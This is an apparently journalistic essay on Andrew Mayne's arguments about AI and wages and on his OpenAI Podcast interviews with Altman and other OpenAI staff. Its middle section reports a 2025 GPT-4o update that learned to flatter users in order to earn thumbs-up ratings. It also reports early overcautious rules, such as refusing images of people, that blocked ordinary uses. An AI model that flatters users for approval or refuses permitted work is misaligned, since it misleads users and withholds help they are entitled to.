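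Restrepo also points out that Ricardo's theory doesn't require both trading partners to specialise, contrary to a common reading. A large enough partner makes both goods and sets their relative price, as the machines do in the example once a machine-hour costs $2. The common reading appears in a defence of comparative advantage that Econlib (2026) published in May. There, scarce compute is expected to force machines to specialise, leaving people the work that needs judgment and physical presence.

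Matthew Barnett is more pessimistic. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI, he treats AGI as a huge addition to the supply of labour. He uses a standard formula for output, *Y* = *AL*ᵃ*K*ᵇ, where *L* is labour, *K* capital and *A* the level of technology. The wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, *aAL*ᵃ⁻¹*K*ᵇ. If *a* is 0.6 and labour grows tenfold while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls to about 40% of its previous level.

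More capital or better technology can offset the fall in wages, and Barnett thinks this could go on for many years. In the long run, he expects innovation to run into physical limits while land and energy stay scarce. When only people work, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because the workforce shrinks until wages recover. Machines that need less energy than a person would remove that floor. Barnett guesses there is roughly a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and two in three within 100. He doesn't equate this with starvation, since people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

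Barnett and Restrepo differ largely over whether anything besides compute stays scarce. If output can keep growing in step with compute, wages level off, but if land or energy limits that growth, wages eventually fall. It's hard to be confident about either outcome over a century. But Mayne's case depends on demand for human labour continuing to rise however many machines there are, and neither model predicts that.

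### His later answers

Mayne returned to the subject in *Will AI displace humans in the economy and culture?*, a long essay on his blog. He opens by calling the question of how much compute it takes to replace human workers "unnecessarily reductive". (In Restrepo's model, that amount of compute caps the wage.) Mayne argues that people may not prefer a fully automated service, and that a well-connected person using automation may outcompete automation alone.

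Restrepo addresses the preference for human workers by imagining an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human. If enough compute can make up for the missing human touch, people's preferences make replacing a therapist more expensive but not impossible. This seems less convincing when customers want a particular person. The neuroscientist David Eagleman interviewed Mayne for Inner Cosmos' *What will AI mean for the economy?*, and the topics listed for the episode include Tom Cruise's stunts. Audiences pay partly because Cruise really did them, which more compute can't change, but only a few people can make a living this way. The list also includes a shortage of air-conditioner repairmen, a more ordinary job that a good enough robot could do.

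The well-connected person with AI is a good description of who might prosper, but it doesn't establish how many such people the economy needs. If AI lets each of ten salespeople serve ten times as many customers, they will all keep their jobs only if the number of customers also grows tenfold.

In the third episode of the OpenAI Podcast, released in July 2025, Mayne discussed jobs and growth with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, and Ronnie Chatterji, its chief economist (OpenAI, 2025). Mayne predicted that more people would work at OpenAI after AGI than before it, and Lightcap agreed. Lightcap also expected that a company that once needed 100,000 people might come to need 50,000, then 5,000, and eventually 100. Both predictions could come true if cheap AI creates enough new business.

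Lightcap asked whether cutting the price of good legal advice a hundredfold might raise demand for it a thousandfold. Whether that helps lawyers depends on how much human work remains in each piece of advice. If that work falls to a hundredth of what it was, a thousandfold rise in demand means ten times as many jobs. If it falls to a ten-thousandth, nine in ten jobs disappear. Mayne's own example was that a company that uses AI to write to foreign customers may then need human translators for the business that follows. This is plausible for the models of 2025, but he gave no figures, and a better model could translate the later business as well.

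The job market in 2026 can't settle the argument, because employment can stay healthy until late in the process of automation. Mayne might still count it in his favour that Newport, who had doubted that Sora would last, has since taken up the question of why AI isn't taking people's jobs. In one scenario from the Effective Altruism Forum calculator, AI does most of the work while people still have full employment and rising wages. It then displaces them rapidly around 2030, and by 2034 almost nobody has a job. A slower scenario shows no job losses until the late 2030s. These are toy scenarios, and their dates depend on their inputs, but both Mayne and his critics would expect full employment while machines are scarce. A better test would be to compare the price of compute with the value of the routine work it could do.

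### Protective laws and basic income

Mayne expects record growth and low unemployment "provided we don't screw it up", by which he mostly means over-regulating. His main warning is India after independence, where he says laws to protect jobs held back the economy for decades. That system, the License Raj, went well beyond protecting jobs, since firms needed official permission to open or expand a factory. Its record is a strong argument against that kind of control, but a much weaker one against rules such as severance for workers who lose their jobs to AI. China, which Mayne says eclipsed India, had central planning for the first three of those decades.

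He is more careful about the European Union. He says one can argue that legislation and cautious investors are among the causes of its slow growth, but his growth figures don't separate those causes from differences in inflation or population.

Smith starts from much the same economics but argues that if people's wages depend on AI not taking too much energy and land, governments should limit by law how much data centres can use. Mayne doesn't consider this possibility, though his argument relies just as heavily on machines staying scarce.

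Mayne says a universal basic income is worth discussing but addresses a problem, mass unemployment, that "probably won't exist" in the form some people foresee. A basic income could still be useful under full employment, though. In Restrepo's model, people keep working while almost all the income goes to whoever owns the compute, and a basic income would be one way to share it.

### GPT-2, caution and what he leaves out

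In his account of joining OpenAI, Mayne recalls the company's first well-known decision to hold back a model. He says people joked about GPT-2 being "maybe too dangerous to release", and adds, "That's laughable now", but he also stresses that nothing like GPT-2 existed at the time.

In February 2019, OpenAI gave more modest reasons than the joke suggests, saying it was worried about malicious uses such as misleading news stories, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. It published a small version first and larger ones in stages, then released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Mayne is right that GPT-2 looks feeble now, but the decision has to be judged on what OpenAI knew in 2019, and it gave up fairly little by waiting nine months to see what people did with the smaller versions. The worry about cheap, plausible text also applies more strongly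 to models that write better.

Mayne gave his most direct public advice on using AI safely in an August 2023 talk with Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, recorded as OpenAI's *AI Literacy* (2023). He said it was tempting to tell people that AI is perfect, but he wanted them to "read the label before they use it". He described models as prediction machines so that users who get a wrong answer know to try again or supply more information. He also said that AI tools amplify people and are "not replacements". Ten months later, in *Reason*, he more frankly described the goal of commercial AI as replacing cognitive tasks in the workplace, or "replacing neurons with transistors", and his economic argument depends on this later description.

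In the talk he said that introducing AI too slowly does harm, as does introducing it too quickly. A retired doctor in the audience wanted proper trials before doctors used ChatGPT on patients. One of the speakers, apparently Mayne, agreed about testing but replied that people die every day from bad diagnoses, so delay also leads to deaths. He said he had told an enthusiastic team to consult more medical experts before publicising its work, partly because he feared that problems discovered later could halt development too early. That is a good reason for caution, though it has as much to do with protecting the technology as with protecting patients.

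Mayne came closest to expressing a broader worry when someone asked whether researchers would stop learning if AI did their reading. He admitted that he sometimes pastes in code from the model without looking at it, and said people may be building a world "that might be too complex", in which things "might really break". He suggested that anyone who wants to understand the details use AI as a patient tutor. Brundage suggested borrowing a practice from aviation, where pilots occasionally take over from the autopilot to keep their skills fresh.

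Neither the talk nor the *Reason* essay discusses human extinction or people losing control of AI systems. The essay mentions companies building AI systems to work as AI researchers, and Mayne expects these systems to become smarter than the people who made them. Many people who worry about losing control start from that prospect, but Mayne concludes from it that demand for human AI researchers will grow.

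## The OpenAI Podcast and its interviews with Sam Altman and OpenAI staff

Mayne argues under his own name in his essays, but on the OpenAI Podcast, which OpenAI owns, he mostly asks questions. The first episode came out on 18 June 2025. OpenAI accurately describes the series as conversations with "the people building with and working at OpenAI". By 4 June 2026 it had released 20 numbered episodes, 19 of which had at least one OpenAI employee as a guest. The exception was a live recording with four startups at the company's developer conference. No guest has come on as a critic, and the other outsiders have included executives from the chip company Broadcom, which had just signed a deal with OpenAI, and the investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm backed OpenAI early.

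The argument for listening anyway is that the podcast offers access to OpenAI's people. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI has started a new podcast* called the episodes "the closest link we have to the inner thoughts of OpenAI". Mayne also knows many of the guests. In *My interview with the team who made ChatGPT*, he told his newsletter readers that the two men in the second episode were "really great guys who were fun to work with". Listeners to that episode will gather that he used to work at OpenAI, because he talks about meetings he attended. But when he introduces episodes 2 and 10, he doesn't mention his old job, his consultancy or his investment fund. By contrast, the journalist Casey Newton begins Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, his column about an evening with OpenAI's chief executive, by saying that his boyfriend works at Anthropic.

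### Sam Altman in the first episode

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was the first guest and talked for 40 minutes. Mayne first asked about parenthood, and Altman said his children would never be smarter than AI. TechRadar's *‘My kids will never be smarter than AI’* called the question a softball and criticized the parenting advice. The criticism of the question is fair, though Altman's answer was memorable. Fortune also put the remark in a headline, *OpenAI CEO says his kids will ‘never be smarter than AI’* (Freedman, 2025).

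On AGI, Altman said that today's models had already passed the definitions many people would have given five years earlier. He reserved "superintelligence" for a system that could discover new science by itself or greatly speed up the people doing it. He had said much the same about AGI in March 2025 to Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, calling the term "almost completely devalued" in *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

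Mayne asked when GPT-5 would arrive, and Altman said probably that summer. OpenAI released it in August. They also discussed the company's confusing model names, and whether an improved GPT-5 should keep its name or become 5.1. OpenAI chose to change the number and released GPT-5.1 in November. Neither of them foresaw how attached people were to the old model, GPT-4o. Platformer judged GPT-5 clearly better at coding and creative writing, but its launch set off a backlash. Heath recounts in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* that users missed GPT-4o so much that OpenAI quickly brought it back.

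The privacy question concerned the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI over the use of its articles, in which a court had ordered the company to keep chats it would normally have deleted. Altman called the newspaper's demand an overreach and said OpenAI would fight it. Nobody was there to present the newspaper's argument that the chats might contain evidence of copying. The following week, Altman and Brad Lightcap appeared before a live audience on Hard Fork, a podcast that Newton hosts with Kevin Roose of the Times. Altman brought up the lawsuit himself almost as soon as he reached the stage, and the hosts later described the interview as "a little spicy".

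But friendly interviews can also produce useful answers. In a friendly chat that July, Altman told the comedian Theo Von that conversations with an AI have no equivalent of the legal privilege that protects what people tell a therapist, as eWeek's *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* reported. Users needed to know that. Altman gave Mayne a similarly useful answer when he said he was surprised that people trust ChatGPT so much, since AI hallucinates. Barchart's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Shocked ‘People Have a High Degree of Trust’* (2025) quotes him as saying, "It should be the tech that you don't trust that much."

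Altman also criticised social media feeds for doing some harm to users and society by showing people whatever kept them on the site. About three months later OpenAI launched Sora, which had its own feed. The longest part of the episode, about eight minutes, was about Stargate, the company's project to finance and build enormous data centres. By the time Thompson interviewed Altman again that autumn, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, OpenAI had announced deals with Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle, among others.

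### Two interviews about advertising

Advertising is the best subject for comparing Mayne with an independent host, because Altman discussed it with both Mayne and Thompson within about three months. Readers can also check his answers against OpenAI's later decisions.

Thompson argued that serving billions of users meant advertising and asked whether Altman disagreed. "I hope not," Altman answered, adding that he wasn't opposed to it and that subscriptions were a great business. Thompson replied that most people don't pay for productivity software. He said that even crude adverts would be well targeted because people already type what they want into ChatGPT, and that OpenAI was "already late". Altman suggested that OpenAI might instead take a fee of about 2% when someone bought a product they had found through Deep Research, ChatGPT's research tool, but said it would never accept money to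 change what the tool recommended. He wouldn't say what the company would never do. A few minutes later, after they had discussed the Chinese model DeepSeek, Thompson returned to advertising and got much the same answer.

Altman and Mayne discussed adverts for just over four minutes. Altman said he wasn't totally against them and had bought things he saw on Instagram, according to CX Today's *OpenAI Ponders Adverts on ChatGPT as It Bids to Reimagine Commerce Experiences*. He objected in particular to changing the model's answers in favour of whoever paid more. Barchart's *Sam Altman is open to ads on ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that he "would hate that as a user" and that it would destroy trust.

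Search Engine Land described Altman's tone on adverts as softer on the podcast than in his March interview with Thompson. The change is slight, since he had told Thompson he wasn't opposed to them. Thompson got more detail about the business, including a percentage, but he was pressing Altman to run adverts, not speaking for users who would rather not see them. Mayne's interview produced the clearer promise to users. Two interviews can't show how much of the difference comes from who owns the show, because Thompson writes about business strategy and would probably have asked about revenue anywhere.

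Neither host established whether or when adverts were coming, though by June there were already reports they could have asked about. The Keyword's *Sam Altman says OpenAI may explore ads in ChatGPT* notes that in April, reports citing internal documents had suggested adverts for free users in 2026. No account of the podcast exchange describes Mayne raising those reports.

The documents were a better guide than either interview. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), recorded that October, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that ChatGPT would probably try adverts at some point. OpenAI announced them for the free and cheaper versions in January 2026. Tubefilter's *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a last resort business model* (2026) notes that in 2024 he had called advertising a "last resort" and said it put a company's incentives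 somewhat out of line with its users'.

OpenAI says it keeps adverts separate from ChatGPT's answers, so by its own account it has kept to the limit Altman described to Mayne. Altman later defended the advertising plan by saying that users would rightly leave if OpenAI abused it. "We are not stupid," he says in PPC Land's *Sam Altman calls Anthropic's Super Bowl ads dishonest in live interview*. That argument is less reassuring given his own example on the podcast, where he told Mayne that Google Search felt as if it had degraded, and hundreds of millions of people still use it.

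Mayne's show returned to the subject in February 2026, in a 25-minute episode with one guest, Asad Awan, who helps lead OpenAI's advertising work. Going by the chapter times, the episode spent a little under three minutes on scepticism about adverts and 100 seconds on sensitive conversations. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* raises a problem that needs more time than that. OpenAI promised to keep adverts away from sensitive topics, but to keep that promise ChatGPT would have to recognise those topics among billions of highly personal questions.

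### How ChatGPT came out

Mayne's history with the company is most useful in the second episode, which OpenAI (2025) released on 1 July. He interviewed Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, about its launch in November 2022.

Chen said the decision was still open the night before. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, had asked the model ten hard questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. Chen said this was because people who build a model get used to it so quickly that they can't see it as a newcomer would.

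Altman gave Stratechery a more specific reason. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 that August and planned to build the chatbot on it. GPT-3.5 no longer seemed very good by comparison, and many people feared that nobody would care about a chatbot based on it. Altman worried instead that releasing GPT-4 and a chat interface together would be too big a shock. By his account, most people were against releasing the weaker version first, but he finally said, "Let's do it."

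Mayne, OpenAI's best-known prompt engineer, remembered a meeting about a "low key research preview" of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 had been available for months, he said, and on the usual tests ChatGPT looked like the same model with an interface that needed less prompting. OpenAI underestimated how much it mattered that people no longer had to be good at prompting. Turley told BG2Pod, a podcast hosted by two technology investors, that ChatGPT was free at first because OpenAI meant it as a demo and planned to wind it down after a month.

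The name was also decided late, as the product was going to be called "Chat with GPT-3.5" until roughly the day before launch. Tom's Guide reported that it was nearly just "Chat", which isn't what Turley said. Altman told Thompson that he came back from a trip, heard the long name and said, "Absolutely not."

Turley said that on ChatGPT's first day he thought the dashboard was broken. On the second day he attributed the traffic to Japanese Reddit users, and on the third he expected it to die off. By the fourth he thought ChatGPT would change the world. The site kept going down as OpenAI ran out of processors and database connections, so the team put up an error page with a short poem, apparently written by GPT-3. The team had also left out chat history, the first thing users asked for.

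Mayne then told a story that conflicts with Altman's account. At the company Christmas party, several weeks after the launch, he heard Altman tell the staff that the excitement would die down, as things do on the internet. But Altman told Thompson that he knew what was coming by the fifth day, and that he gathered the company to warn them it would be "very crazy". Perhaps Altman was trying to calm people at the party, or one of the two has misremembered. Mayne told the story as a joke about how wrong everyone had been, then asked how the team kept the site running.

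### Flattery, politics and faces

In April 2025 OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. When Mayne asked what had happened, Chen explained that OpenAI trains its models partly on human feedback. Mayne asked for an example, and Chen said users might give a thumbs up to answers they enjoy. If the company trains the model to earn more of these without balancing that against other aims, he said, the model can learn to flatter.

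This is a clear explanation, and Mayne's request for an example helped. But Chen then said that OpenAI had caught the problem fairly early, after a small fraction of heavy users noticed it. Mayne supported him by recalling that an explanation had appeared within about 48 hours. He didn't bring up OpenAI's own account, published in May, which was more critical of the company. OpenAI wrote that some testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but that it went ahead because its other measures looked good.

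Mayne then said that social media companies make money from the time people spend because they can show more adverts, and asked how OpenAI would weigh pleasing people against being useful to them. Turley answered that people use ChatGPT to get things done, and that a better product often takes less of their time. He said OpenAI looked at whether people came back after three months and did not optimise for time spent. He said that incentives determine outcomes, and he thought OpenAI had the right ones.

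Six months later, in January 2026, the company announced adverts. Even if advertisers have no influence on answers, every extra message is another chance to show an advert. Turley's team may continue to ignore time spent, but it would now have a financial incentive to increase it, which he hadn't had to consider in July.

Before asking Chen and Turley for their views on political bias, Mayne argued that models sound left-leaning because they learn from corporate prose, ordinary news and a lot of academic writing, and that the first version of Elon Musk's Grok turned out the same way. Chen called neutrality "a measurement problem". He wanted the model to be centrist by default, with some freedom for users to steer it towards conservative or liberal views. Turley added that OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, its rules for the model's behaviour, so that critics can tell a bug from a policy they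 dislike. Mayne didn't ask, and nobody explained, how OpenAI measured the centre or how far its models were from it.

He asked instead how hard a model should push back against someone who thinks the earth is flat. Chen had just said that OpenAI preferred the model to work out the truth together with a mistaken user rather than reject the belief outright. That could be good teaching, but a model that has learned to seek thumbs-up ratings could also end up agreeing with the user. The three had discussed that failure a few minutes earlier but did not connect it to the approach Chen described.

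Mayne also asked about the relationships people were forming with ChatGPT. Turley said that young people increasingly used it as a "thought partner", which often helped them but could do harm, and that OpenAI had to detect the harmful cases. Mayne then moved on to the memory feature, which he likes. About six weeks later, users' reaction to losing GPT-4o made attachment to ChatGPT a public issue, and Heath questioned Turley about it on The Verge's podcast Decoder.

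OpenAI had also become less strict, and Mayne had seen it happen. The first public version of DALL·E wouldn't make pictures of people. He asked how much of the change was cultural and how much came from better technical control. According to OpenAI's transcript, the answer was both. Turley described an early "conservatism" that blocked many good uses. When ChatGPT began accepting photos, for example, the team debated greying out every face. That would have prevented cruel remarks and guesses about people's character, but it would also have stopped anyone from asking about a haircut. Turley preferred to allow faces, study what went wrong and adjust.

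He made an exception for the worst dangers, such as bioweapons, where he said planning for the worst case is right. He said that applying it everywhere leads to needless restrictions. This distinction is sensible, though it is less clear where flattery belongs, since it does little damage in most conversations but reaches a very large number of people. Mayne mostly asked for fewer restrictions. He wanted to know why he couldn't make any face he liked, and asked for a "blunt mode" that would tell him when he sounded tired.

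Mayne's technical background lets him ask more detailed questions than many interviewers could. He asked whether OpenAI's new image generator had improved because it used a model of GPT-4's size, which might help with "variable binding", or keeping each property attached to the right object in a complicated picture. Chen said there were many causes. Mayne also praised a competitor on OpenAI's own show, calling Anthropic's Sonnet "fantastic" for coding. He said that o4-mini was the first OpenAI model he had been very happy with for the kind of programming he did.

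### Explaining reasoning models

Chen gave the simplest account of reasoning in that second episode. Chen explained that an ordinary chatbot answers a question almost at once, while the newer kind of system works on a hard task in the background and returns something close to the best answer it can produce. Later guests discussed reasoning further. Episodes 5 (August 2025), 17 (April 2026) and 20 (June 2026) are largely about mathematics and discovery, and episode 11 covers ChatGPT's move to reasoning models.

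The tenth, OpenAI's *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead* (2025), has the most detailed example. Mayne's guests were Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI's science programme, and Alex Lupsasca, a physicist who had recently joined it. Lupsasca had found new symmetries in the equations that describe black holes, and Chen challenged him to try a hard problem on the company's best model. It went like this:

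1. He gave the model the equation and asked for its symmetries. After five minutes it answered that there were none.
2. He tried an easier version, with empty space in place of the black hole. After nine minutes it gave the right answer.
3. He repeated the hard question in the same chat. After 18 minutes it got that right too.

Lupsasca said the calculation was at the edge of his own abilities, and he was "shell-shocked" for days. The result is impressive, but the second step helped, because the easy answer showed the model what kind of symmetry to look for. His paper had also been public since June, so the model might have simply found it, though its failure at the first attempt makes that less likely.

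Weil drew a more practical lesson, that models are still often wrong on problems at the limit of their ability. He guessed that if a model solves a problem 5% of the time, a user might have to ask ten times to have the odds in their favour. Ten attempts actually give a 40% chance of at least one right answer (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and it takes 14 to pass 50%. Someone who gives up after three will see only failures 86% of the time and wrongly conclude that the model can't solve the problem. This supports Mayne's complaint about researchers who dismiss models too quickly. But at that rate 19 in 20 answers are wrong, and Lupsasca could pick out the right one only because he had already solved the problem.

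Mayne also said some sceptical listeners would ask why they should trust the models with science when, a year earlier, the models couldn't spell "strawberry". Weil replied with a story about a physicist at Lawrence Livermore, the American nuclear laboratory, who had asked o1-preview, an early reasoning model, a series of questions about a copper rod under extreme pressure. The questions got harder, from undergraduate level to one for someone with 20 years at the lab, and the model got them all right. That is good evidence that the model knew physics, but it doesn't explain why it would struggle with spelling. Mayne could have explained this, since he had spent years telling people that models read tokens and not letters, but he instead asked how Lupsasca's colleagues were using the tools.

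Weil predicted that science would follow a pattern he had seen before, in which a model goes from barely managing a task to being indispensable within six to twelve months. The first part of his prediction has held up well. In episode 20, a little over six months later, three OpenAI researchers discussed how a general-purpose model had helped disprove an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They also described checking the proof, which still required people who knew the mathematics.
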